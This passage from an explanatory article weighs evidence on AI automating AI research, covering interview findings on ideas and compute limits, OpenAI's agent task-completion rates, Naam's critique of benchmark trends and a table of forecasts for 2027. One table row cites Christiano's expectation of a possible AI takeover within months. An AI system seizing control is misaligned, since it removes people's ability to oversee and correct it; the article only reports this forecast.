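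The remaining part may be the hardest to automate. In 15 of Field's interviews, researchers distinguished carrying out experiments from having good ideas, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the valuable ones. Others thought models could already produce plenty of ideas, and that the difficulty was telling which were bad.

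Researchers named computing power as a limit in 11 interviews, more than any other. An AI can write a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but they still have to be run on chips that other teams want. Kaplan writes in his December 2026 paper on measuring capabilities that most of the recent growth in what models can do has come from better algorithms, not more compute, which suggests that AI could speed up progress without more chips. But he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for the research that finds those algorithms. Researchers in five interviews named data as a further limit, and in subjects such as drug discovery they may have to wait months for a laboratory result.

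A burst of progress can also come from a single technique and then fade. Epoch AI traced the earlier acceleration to reasoning models, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. If one of those causes was a new method that the company has since exhausted, progress could slow again even as its researchers use more AI.

The most direct evidence for the sceptics comes from the work companies give their own agents. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks without help, among tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That was double the 23% in March, but the agents still failed or needed help on more than half of these tasks. Success also varied widely by type of task, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing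 the code that serves models to users.

Naam bases his case against benchmark trends on data of this kind. He thinks the trends mislead because benchmark designers favour tidy tasks with a clear right answer. He uses the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. From June to October, that length grew much more slowly than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. He uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published figures as detailed. His evidence doesn't directly contradict METR's, because the two concern different companies and different kinds of task.

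### What each side expects in 2027

| Who | Expectation |
|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and a 35–65% chance before 2028 of AI that can do all white-collar work, unless developers slow down |
| Christiano | Very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months of November 2026 |
| Mowshowitz | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not |
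| OpenAI | Its target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028 |
| Naam | AI will not come close to doing real research tasks that take a person years, as influential forecasts predict for 2027 |

The difference depends on whether the acceleration compounds. If progress begins 2027 at twice its old pace and stays there, the year brings two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace then doubles over the course of the year, the year brings 2.9 years' worth, and if it doubles every four months, 6.7 years' worth. Cotra's warning that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year assumes this kind of compounding. A second measurement like METR's, six months after the first, would help show whether it is happening.

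OpenAI's figures could also help show which side is right. Between March and October, the odds of an agent completing a two-to-four-hour task almost tripled, from 0.30 to 0.85. If the odds keep rising at that rate, agents will complete about 87% of such tasks by December 2027. Companies would find that very useful, but they would still need people for the failures and for longer projects. A superhuman AI researcher would have to complete nearly all of these tasks, as well as projects that take a person months. If the success rate is still below 70% in the summer of 2027, the forecasts from November will look much too early.
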